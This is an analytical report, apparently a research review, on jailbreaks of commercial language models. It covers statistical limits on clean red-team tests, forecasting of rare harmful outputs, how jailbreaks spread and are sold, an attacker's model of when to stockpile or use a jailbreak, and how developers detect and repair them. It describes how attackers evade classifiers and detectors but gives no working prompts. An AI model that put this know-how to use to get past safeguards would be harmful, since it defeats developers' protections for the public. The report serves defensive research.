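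### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Testing is not the only reason to trust a product. Littlewood and Strigini's formula has a more general form for an observer who already has an opinion about the rate:

R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The constants a and b represent that opinion. With a = 1, the observer starts with even odds of lasting b hours, and after a clean test of t₀ hours has even odds of lasting another b + t₀. To claim even odds of lasting a million hours after a clean test of 1,000, an observer must therefore have started with even odds of lasting 999,000. The test adds almost nothing to that figure, so the earlier belief needs its own evidence.

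A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence. If a company's methods succeeded on all n of its previous products, an observer with no other information would put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A hypothetical record of four successes out of four would give 83%. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

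The record on jailbreaks gives little support for strong claims based on a clean test. Participants in a bounty on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers submitted 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's clean result therefore did not predict what those experts could do.

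Layered defenses are a better source of confidence. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 10% of attacks are skillful, and that each safeguard misses 10% of these, independently of the other, and none of the rest. Each still misses 1% of all attacks, but one attack in 1,000 gets past both, instead of one in 10,000.

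Safeguards that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming conversations, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The combination also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did together. Because the conversations were fixed, the results don't show how the combination would perform against someone trying to defeat both parts at once.

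A developer can also make a claim that is easier to test. Anthropic said it aimed to make a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 very expensive to produce and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly, but it did not promise that nobody would find one. It began keeping customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The detection claim needs much less testing. If monitoring catches all of 59 trial attacks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of attacks like those. Real attackers may behave differently from the people who stage the trials.

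Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining several kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but not strong enough for the most demanding systems. In 2011 they rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What a developer can claim, and how confidently, depends on the system and the available evidence. When the evidence falls short, they argued, the honest choices are to accept limited confidence, set a less demanding requirement or not deploy the system. Setting a less demanding requirement is partly a political decision about acceptable risk.

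### Is an hour of deployment worth an hour of testing?

The calculations above used comparable hours. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict reliability only in the environment the tests represent, and that engineers had no method for converting them to another environment. For jailbreaks, the conversion can at least be written down. If people spend E ordinary hours searching a deployed model, and each is worth w hours of testing, then

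expected discoveries = λ × w × E

The value of w is uncertain, and the influences on it point in both directions.

Testers' greater skill usually makes w less than 1. Clymer and colleagues base their safety case on red team members who are more competent than the average novice attacker and have comparable resources and good incentives. Testers may also have better access than attackers, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating an hour of deployment as equal to an hour of such testing overstates the risk.

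Account bans also lower w, because testers usually keep their accounts while attackers may lose theirs. Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. In an invented example, a tester needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak and would have received 20 bans, each adding three hours. An attacker would then need 100 hours, so ignoring the bans would overstate the discovery rate by a factor of 2.5.

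Duplicated search can move the estimate either way. If half of the 1,700 test hours went into ideas that other testers had already tried, the test contained only 850 useful hours, and the bound doubles to 0.0035 an hour. If nine-tenths of the search in deployment is duplicated, the hypothetical 10,000 hours a month amount to only 1,000 useful ones. Duplication is probably more common among the many users of a deployed model, so on balance it should lower w.

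Testers and attackers have different motives. A bounty pays testers to find a universal jailbreak, whereas an attacker may need the answer to only one question. Such an attacker will often stop at a narrow jailbreak, which lowers the discovery rate for universal ones but also means that a test counting only universal jailbreaks understates how often attackers get something they can use. Testers also give up when the likely reward no longer justifies the time, while a determined attacker may continue for much longer, which raises w.

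A clean test can be misleading even if testing hours and attack hours are comparable on average, because the best of the many people searching after release may be far better than anyone in the test. As an invented and extreme example, suppose that one person in 50 finds a universal jailbreak after five hours on average, and everyone else never finds one. The average rate is 0.004 an hour, more than twice the upper bound from 1,700 clean hours. If everybody searched at that average rate, a 1,700-hour test would come out clean about 0.1% of the time. But a test with 50 people working 34 hours each has a 36% chance of including nobody who can find a universal jailbreak, and then it is certain to come out clean.

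The number of testers therefore matters as well as the number of hours. If fifty testers all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 6% of people have such a talent. A deployment with 10,000 searchers could then include nearly 600 people with it. Experts broke Anthropic's earlier classifiers after the bounty had failed, so this is a practical concern.

A clean test has limited value even if w is very low. If an hour of deployment counted as a hundredth of an hour of testing, the invented 10,000 hours a month would equal 1,200 hours of testing over a year. The bound from the 1,700-hour test would still allow up to an 88% chance of at least one universal jailbreak in that year.

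### Forecasting from near misses

An evaluator learns more from a clean test by also recording how close each attempt came to success. Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A set of prompts can produce no failures when the evaluator tries each one once, even if their elicitation probabilities range from one in a billion to several percent.

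Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which takes less. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version.

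Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment. They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line at high scores:

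ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in n should exceed the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n, so the forecast for a deployment of n prompts is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in prompts. Here is an example with invented scores.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Elicitation probability |
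|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

An evaluator with 1,000 prompts could observe the first two rows and would probably find no prompt that succeeds more than a few percent of the time. The line predicts that the most effective of 100,000 prompts would succeed about one time in five.

The overall risk can be high even if no single prompt is very effective. If 100,000 prompts each get one response, and each response has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

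### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, another AI model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They used two Claude models, both before and after safety training. In most experiments, success meant producing one particular harmful sentence, because its probability is quick to calculate.

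The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average error was less than two percentage points. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

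They also ran a smaller experiment, closer to real jailbreaking, in which they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key term from the instructions appeared anywhere. The forecasts in this experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But the experiment used only 10,000 prompts, and a response can contain a key term without giving instructions that would work.

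Later results are less reassuring. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the top few scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true line bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked, the forecast will be too low. For example, if one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance in similar ways, so their tests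 probably missed fewer kinds of prompt than a test of real traffic would.

The method also treats each prompt as a separate draw, whereas a persistent attacker may try the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the effect of repeated attempts. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The fraction of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success.

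If α were 0.3, a method that succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts would succeed on about 80% within 1,000. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini but overtook it by the 15th. A test that allows only one attempt per request can therefore rank attack methods in the wrong order.

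### Adaptive attackers and later inventions

All these forecasts assume that deployment prompts resemble test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied neither attackers who adapt to a model's responses nor changes in the kinds of prompts people send. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, and far smaller than the billions of prompts a popular model receives.

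When an attacker adapts, the number of prompts tried becomes a less reliable guide to how extreme the best one will be. In an invented case that favors the attacker, a jailbreak requires 20 choices with ten options each, and the attacker can tell from the model's responses which option works best at each step. The attacker then needs only 200 prompts to find the best of 10²⁰ combinations, whereas a forecast based on 200 random prompts would treat the best prompt as a one-in-200 event.

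A test before release can't include attack methods that nobody has invented yet. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, models had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. Training the model to make its worst failures more predictable reduced the error by a factor of almost 60, but this required samples of the attacks used in deployment, and a developer can't collect samples of jailbreaks that don't exist yet.

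*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which runs a model on realistic prompts, becomes less informative as the behavior becomes rarer. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecasts after release, using the prompts that people are sending. The developer could then see the highest elicitation probability rise before a harmful answer appears. This would help with gradual changes in use, but an attacker who develops a jailbreak on another company's model might need only one prompt to bypass the developer's safeguards.

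## How do jailbreaks spread, and why are some held back?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it publicly, share it with a small group, sell access to it or keep it secret. The choice affects how many people can misuse the model and how soon the developer learns about the jailbreak.

### Where people share jailbreaks

The fullest record of public sharing during ChatGPT's first year is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, websites that collect prompts and two open datasets. *Do Anything Now* counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days.

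Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, small families came from two accounts, with 42 days between the first post and the last. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

Part of that gap arises because a family with two posts will usually show a shorter span than one with 30, even if people use both for equally long. If every family circulated for 220 days and people posted at random times, two posts would span 73 days on average and 30 posts would span 206. Several of the large families' spans are also right-censored, because people were still posting in them when the collection ended.

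People can go on sharing a jailbreak after it stops working, so the researchers also tested prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Prompts from the largest families succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The November version refused many of them even when they contained a simple sum, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it to recognize the prompts themselves. Slightly reworded prompts succeeded 27% to 39% of the time.

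The success rate of prompts from the smaller families fell a little less, from 64% to 16%, and three of these prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. A jailbreak that fewer people share may therefore last longer, although the difference is modest. These success rates also cover many mild requests, such as those for legal or financial advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak.

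New families of jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family appeared on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, Shen and colleagues found users asking one another not to repost the prompts publicly, so that the developer wouldn't notice them.

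From September 2023, prompt-collecting websites supplied more than three-quarters of the new jailbreaks. Later, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct jailbreak prompts between January and May 2025, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and the rest from security forums. The study didn't monitor the prompt-collecting websites, so the high share for Discord doesn't show that people had moved back there.

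Platforms can also ban public forums. Reddit's main jailbreaking forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). A ban makes jailbreaks harder for newcomers to find. But it also removes a place where developers could read about new ones, and the most committed members can move to private channels.

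### How fast can a jailbreak spread?

CNAS includes the number of people who can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak in its proposed severity scale. A simple way to model how that number grows is the logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that Alhazmi and Malaiya used for flaw discovery. Let N be the number of people who have the jailbreak, K the number who might eventually adopt it and r the initial growth rate:

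dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as fewer people remain to be told. With N₀ people at the start, the solution is

N(t) = K/(1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × exp(−rt))

Suppose 10 people have a jailbreak, 10,000 might adopt it, and the number who have it at first doubles every two days. Then the growth rate r is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day.

| Day | People who have the jailbreak | Growth over the previous week |
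|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | |
| 7 | 110 | 11-fold |
| 14 | 1,100 | 10-fold |
| 21 | 5,900 | 5-fold |
| 28 | 9,400 | 1.6-fold |

If the developer fixes the jailbreak on day 14 instead of day 7, ten times as many people will have obtained it. Delaying the fix from day 21 to day 28 raises the number by 60%. The delay from day 14 to day 21 adds the most people, about 4,800, whereas a delay from day 28 to day 35 adds about 500. By then nearly everyone who wants the jailbreak has it, and further delay mainly gives them more time to use it.

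The outcome is very sensitive to r. If the number of people with the jailbreak doubled every four days instead of every two, only about 370 would have it after three weeks. Requests not to repost a jailbreak could therefore keep it rare for a long time even if some people ignore them.

The logistic curve assumes that people learn of a jailbreak from others who have it, as they might in a private chat group. But a popular public post reaches thousands of people at once. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, 5% of those who don't yet have the jailbreak see such a post each day. After a week, about 3,000 people would have it, compared with 110 in the first example. A developer might have weeks to respond to a jailbreak in a small group but only a day or two after a prominent post.

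Nobody can yet fit these curves to real jailbreaks with much confidence. Shen and colleagues counted posts, but a post may have one reader or ten thousand. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to follow jailbreaks from platform to platform, but they published only one snapshot, and their diagram of how a jailbreak spreads is hypothetical.

### Which jailbreaks do people choose?

Outside researchers can't see which jailbreaks people send to a commercial model, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, used voting records from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down, as a substitute. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site's data from February to December 2023, which contained 76 usable universal jailbreaks. They estimated each jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day by assuming votes changed at a constant rate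 between copies.

The researchers assumed that novices choose well-known jailbreaks, so their chance of picking one is proportional to its net votes. They assumed that experienced users follow trends, so their chance of picking one is proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, with an even chance that a novice or an experienced user made each choice.

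In a made-up example, an old jailbreak has 300 net votes and gains 2 a day, while a new one has 100 and gains 8. Novices choose the old one 75% of the time and experienced users choose it 20% of the time, so the old one makes up just under half of the day's sample. As votes accumulate, the sample shifts toward the new one.

The researchers added 19,650 harmless prompts from real conversations and about 900 hand-checked jailbreaks from the collection by Shen and colleagues. They used the combined data to test a detector, a small language model trained to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on one harmless prompt in 1,000.

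A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks overall and 94.5% in the last month. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% both overall and in the last month. The fixed detector therefore missed about 18 times as many jailbreaks in the last month as the retrained one (5.5% versus 0.3%).

Retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the existing detector labeled the new prompts, and the researchers trained its successor on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as using correct labels throughout, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognize most of the new ones. However, the method depended on a good initial detector. When the researchers had only one week of human labels and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a looser setting of three false alarms per 1,000,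 about the same as without any retraining.

The retrained detector also missed most jailbreaks of two automatically generated kinds that were absent from the data. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A separate method, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. A developer that relies only on self-labeling could miss a new kind of jailbreak and then train the next detector to treat it as harmless.

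The vote data may understate the change over time. Piet and colleagues start each jailbreak's record on the day its votes peaked, which they take as the moment it went viral. If total votes followed a logistic curve, half of the eventual voters would already have found the jailbreak by that day, so the data leave out its early spread. JailbreakChat also stopped adding new material after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, so later changes in that part of the data may mostly be votes moving among older jailbreaks.

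The simulated users also don't react to the detector, but real users would. If a detector blocks 19 of the 20 jailbreaks in circulation, people whose attempts fail will look for one that works, and within a few weeks most attempts may use the twentieth. The detector would then stop far fewer than 95% of attempts, even though it catches 95% of the jailbreaks.

### Does a jailbreak work on other models?

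A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has more potential users and remains useful after one company fixes it. Such transfer was common in 2023. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The evidence from 2025 is less clear. Gasmi and colleagues rewrote their 198 prompts using 71 methods and tested the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of attempts produced harmful content. Only 12 of the methods (16.9%) succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one model family. The paper later describes this as 16.9% of successful prompts transferring, but the figure counts methods, not prompts. A method could also have missed the threshold because it was weak on every model, rather than because it worked on one and failed on another.

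A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what happens when a developer replaces its model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models trained with the same method but different random choices. These choices varied in both pretraining, which teaches a model language from a huge body of text, and post-training, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The study then ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model.

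When two models shared their pretraining and differed only in the random order of post-training, the best jailbreak template for one was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the figure was 27%, still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance.

An attacker doesn't need the very best jailbreak. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on another from a separate pretraining run, where they worked only about 7% less often. Replacing a model therefore changes which jailbreaks work best but leaves most of the strong ones usable, at least when the new model receives the same safety training.

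The models had at most a billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and no separate classifiers. The researchers also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. A jailbreak of a commercial service usually has to get past classifiers as well as the model. When a developer changes the model, it can change the classifiers too or keep the same ones.

### Selling access

Criminals can also pay to benefit from a jailbreak without learning how it works. *Malla* (2024), an early investigation of nine underground marketplaces, examined services that offered to use language models to write malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. The services charged $5 to $199 for work that traditional malware sellers priced at $399.

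Google reported that the market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025. By early 2026, sellers offered subscriptions, customer support and delivery through the messaging app Telegram, according to the security company Rapid7. Most relied on jailbreaks, repackaged commercial services or modified open-weight models instead of building their own models. Google reported in February 2026 that the sellers of one such tool, Xanthorox, claimed to run an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

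The operator of a service that sells access to a jailbroken model may be the only person who knows the jailbreak, while thousands of customers receive the answers. The logistic model would include only one adopter. The operator has good reason to replace the jailbreak when it fails and to keep it secret, since customers who learned it could stop paying. But all the customers' requests pass through accounts that the operator controls, so a developer that finds and bans those accounts can interrupt service for everyone.

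Criminals can also hire skilled people. After the start of 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos saw more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists, including advertisements for prompt engineers. Someone with a working jailbreak can therefore earn money from it immediately, which is a reason not to hold it back.

Demand for jailbreaks may be falling for some uses. Flashpoint, another security company, found that in the first half of 2026 more criminals were running open-source AI tools on their own computers, which reduced their need for underground services. A person who can get adequate help from an unrestricted model doesn't need a jailbreak, so jailbreaks remain valuable for tasks that the best commercial models can do and freely available ones can't.

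Security companies watch these markets closely, but they also sell protection against the threats they describe. The advertisements they read are unreliable, as Xanthorox shows. None of these reports establishes how many working jailbreaks are for sale.

### Waiting for a stronger model

An attacker may have a reason to hold back a jailbreak. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to notice and fix it, and that the next AI model may be much more useful for crime. The essay uses this tradeoff to build a small model of when to use a jailbreak.

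Let h be the jailbreak's half-life in months, so that its chance of still working after x months is 2^(−x/h). Let d be the time in which AI capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what an attacker can gain. A jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still works. Compared with using it now, the expected value of waiting x months is

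U(x) = 2^(−x/h) × (1 + x/d)

The best moment comes when the percentage gain from another day's progress has fallen to the percentage risk of losing the jailbreak that day. The gain is 1/(d + x) a month and the risk is (ln 2)/h, so the best wait is

x* = h/ln 2 − d

or zero if that is negative. The essay takes d to be 4.3 months, from the research organization METR's estimate of how quickly the length of task that AI systems can complete is doubling. Waiting then pays only if h is more than about 3 months.

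| Half-life h (months) | Best wait (months) | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 30.3 | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, an attacker who waits 13 months will more often than not end up with nothing. The wait is still worthwhile on average because the attacker would gain four times as much from a success.

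Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumption about value. If the gain doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had an h longer than d would always benefit from waiting, and so would wait forever, while one with a shorter h would never benefit. For a fraudster who only needs convincing emails, today's models may already be good enough, in which case waiting gains nothing.

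The model also leaves out impatience. If a criminal values money a year from now at half as much as money today, the effect is the same as cutting a 12-month half-life to 6 months, and the best wait falls from 13.0 months to 4.4. The operator of a subscription service, who has customers to satisfy this week, would have almost no time to wait. A government agency planning for a future conflict might be far more patient.

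Another weakness is that the formula allows only one use. An attacker could use a jailbreak now and again later, provided the first use doesn't lead to a fix. Let q be the chance that the first use does lead to a fix. Using the jailbreak now and then again at the best later time is worth 1 + (1 − q)U(x*), and holding it back is worth U(x*). Holding back is better only if q is greater than 1/U(x*), which is about 53% with a half-life of a year. If the developer would catch a single careful use less than half the time, the attacker should use the jailbreak now and again later if it still works. The essay acknowledges that some developers don't reliably fix what they discover, which gives an attacker even less reason to wait when targeting them.

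The steady half-life is also a simplification. GPT-3.5's resistance barely changed between March and June 2023 and then rose sharply by November, so a jailbreak may work for months and then fail after a single update. If an attacker is considering waiting for a particular release that will be twice as valuable as the current model, waiting is worthwhile when the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on the new model. Chang and colleagues' tests on small models suggest that a strong jailbreak might meet that standard if the developer trains the new model in the same way, but probably not if the developer also strengthens the classifiers.

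*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* calls it "reasonably likely" that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but cites no example. It argues by analogy with software exploits, which people do stockpile and which can stay secret for years. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can change a hosted model at any time, and the change could break a jailbreak the developer doesn't know about. The Discord users who asked others not to repost jailbreaks were hiding them from OpenAI, but they were also using them, so they weren't saving them for a better model.

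The essay also suggests that some skilled groups may not have looked for jailbreaks yet because current models are too weak to help them. If they start when a stronger model appears, search effort will jump, and more jailbreaks will be discovered per calendar month. From outside, this would look much like the release of a stockpile, since in both cases sophisticated new attacks would appear soon after the launch.

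### How many jailbreaks are out of sight?

Public posts would be an incomplete record of jailbreaks even if nobody stockpiled them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced red teamers attacking deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty or government testing institutes. A count of only the attacks in academic papers would have missed most of them. These red teamers report what they find, so their jailbreaks are much less worrying than a criminal's private collection.

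Gasmi and colleagues found no jailbreak in public forums that their scoring system rated as high risk, and they took this as a sign that the most serious ones stay private. They didn't look at private channels, so we can't tell from their data whether serious jailbreaks are hidden there or are just rare.

The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks people know. Suppose a bounty finds 20 jailbreaks, public forums contain 30, and 6 appear in both. The bounty therefore found a fifth of the jailbreaks on the forums. If it found the same share of all known jailbreaks, the total is 100, and 56 of them appear on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, but the method undercounts when some animals avoid every trap. It would also undercount jailbreaks that people neither report nor post, so the true total would probably be higher than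 100.

The waiting model shows how large a hidden stock of jailbreaks could become. Suppose attackers discover two jailbreaks a month (an invented figure), each with a half-life of a year, and hold each one for the 13 months given by the formula. About half would fail before anyone used them, so attackers would start using slightly less than one a month. Meanwhile, they would be holding about 18 that still worked. A developer that judged its safeguards by the attacks it saw would not know about those 18.

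If the developer updates its safeguards more often and cuts the half-life of a jailbreak to three months, attackers no longer gain by waiting. They use each jailbreak as soon as they find it, so the hidden stock disappears. The number of new jailbreaks in use rises from about one a month to two, even though attackers discover no more than before and each one lasts a quarter as long.

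## How quickly are jailbreaks noticed and fixed?

A jailbreak remains useful until the developer learns of it and fixes it. When developers publish a repair time at all, they usually measure from the report to the fix, which leaves out the time before anyone reported the jailbreak and any later work on its variants.

### The stages of a repair

| Stage | What ends it | Who normally knows the date |
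|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone who wants the jailbreak fixed recognizes that it works | That person |
| Reporting | The developer receives a description it can act on | The reporter and the developer |
| Triage | The developer reproduces the jailbreak and decides how serious it is | The developer |
| Building a fix | An updated safeguard blocks the reported examples | The developer |
| Deployment | The update is running on every copy of the model | The developer, and anyone who keeps retrying the jailbreak |
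| Checking variants | Tests show that closely related jailbreaks fail too | The developer and any testers it invites |

The stages can overlap, since a developer may temporarily block a whole subject while still working out how serious the jailbreak is. If the developer's own monitoring detects the jailbreak, there is no reporting stage.

Outsiders usually know at most when a jailbreak was reported and when its fix was announced. The report date is only the latest date the jailbreak could have been discovered. The reporter may have found it weeks earlier, and someone else may have found it before that. Suppose a developer releases a model on March 1, receives a report on June 10 and deploys a fix on June 14. It can truthfully say it fixed the jailbreak in four days, but an attacker could have been using it for up to 105 days. Only the developer can narrow that range, using its conversation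 records.

Even cooperative testers may discover a flaw well before they report it. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, its testers combined the flaws with another weakness into a working attack, which they reported immediately. The report date therefore shows when the testers had a working attack. They had found the two flaws earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say how much earlier.

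### Repairing from a few examples

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist every jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and concentrating on fixing them quickly. It pointed out that people had publicly broken even the leading defenses within hours of release.

To test the idea, they took six known jailbreak strategies and showed the defender as few as one successful example of each. A language model then made about 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variants of the example that asked for other harmful things. The researchers tried five ways of using the variants to update a defense. The best was retraining the guard, a separate AI model that checks each prompt before the main model answers. They tested the result on new prompts that used the same strategies, and on altered versions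 of the strategies that the defender had never seen.

After retraining on one example of each strategy, the guard cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on the strategies it had seen and by 93.6% on the unseen versions. The difference matters most against persistent attackers. A hypothetical jailbreak that originally worked half the time would now work on 0.2% of attempts in its familiar form and 3.2% in an altered one. Over 50 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with the familiar form and an 80% chance with the altered one.

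Peng and colleagues also tried filters that search for telltale text patterns. These filters did well on the familiar strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. When the guard was retrained without the generated variants, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

The experiment measured how well a defender can build a fix, not how long a company takes to deliver one. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognize successful jailbreaks afterward, which removes most of the difficulty of detection. They also didn't test attackers who respond to the fix, and they warned that people who knew the method might design jailbreaks around it. Even a fast fix can't do much when a single answer is enough to cause great harm, because the harm may come before the developer has an example to learn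 from.

Researchers have since tried to make updates easier. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tests a small add-on for a model that is already in use. One automated attack, limited to five queries per request, broke the original model on every request tested but never succeeded once the add-on was in place. The test doesn't show whether the add-on would stop an attacker who keeps trying. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) proposes turning each observed attempt into a written rule that guides the model's later responses, with no retraining. Piet and colleagues updated their detector every week using its own labels instead of waiting for reports.

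#### A repair process in commercial use

The most detailed timings come from the Chinese security company Sangfor, which sells a guard that screens conversations with its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largely automated process that has updated this guard since April 2026.

| Step | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare examples | 2 |
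| AI models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless | 5 |
| Automated checks reject bad examples and select the most useful | 3 |
| Retraining | 6 |
| Extra corrective training, needed in two of the six repairs studied | 8 |

A repair therefore takes 16 or 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. The automated process closed 14 of the company's 15 new threats in about two months, while staff had managed at most three or four a month by hand. The remaining threat was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly, and staff took over after two failed rounds.

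These hours mostly cover building the fix. They are counted from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they omit however long the threat went unnoticed. Ming and colleagues write that the pace now depends on how quickly threats are found and how long release review takes, but they give no times for either. Sangfor's staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because the company considers automatic detection of them unreliable. It does use an automatic signal for harmful subjects that are new to the guard, but only a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations triggers a review. Three of the six threats studied in detail were new subjects rather than jailbreaks.

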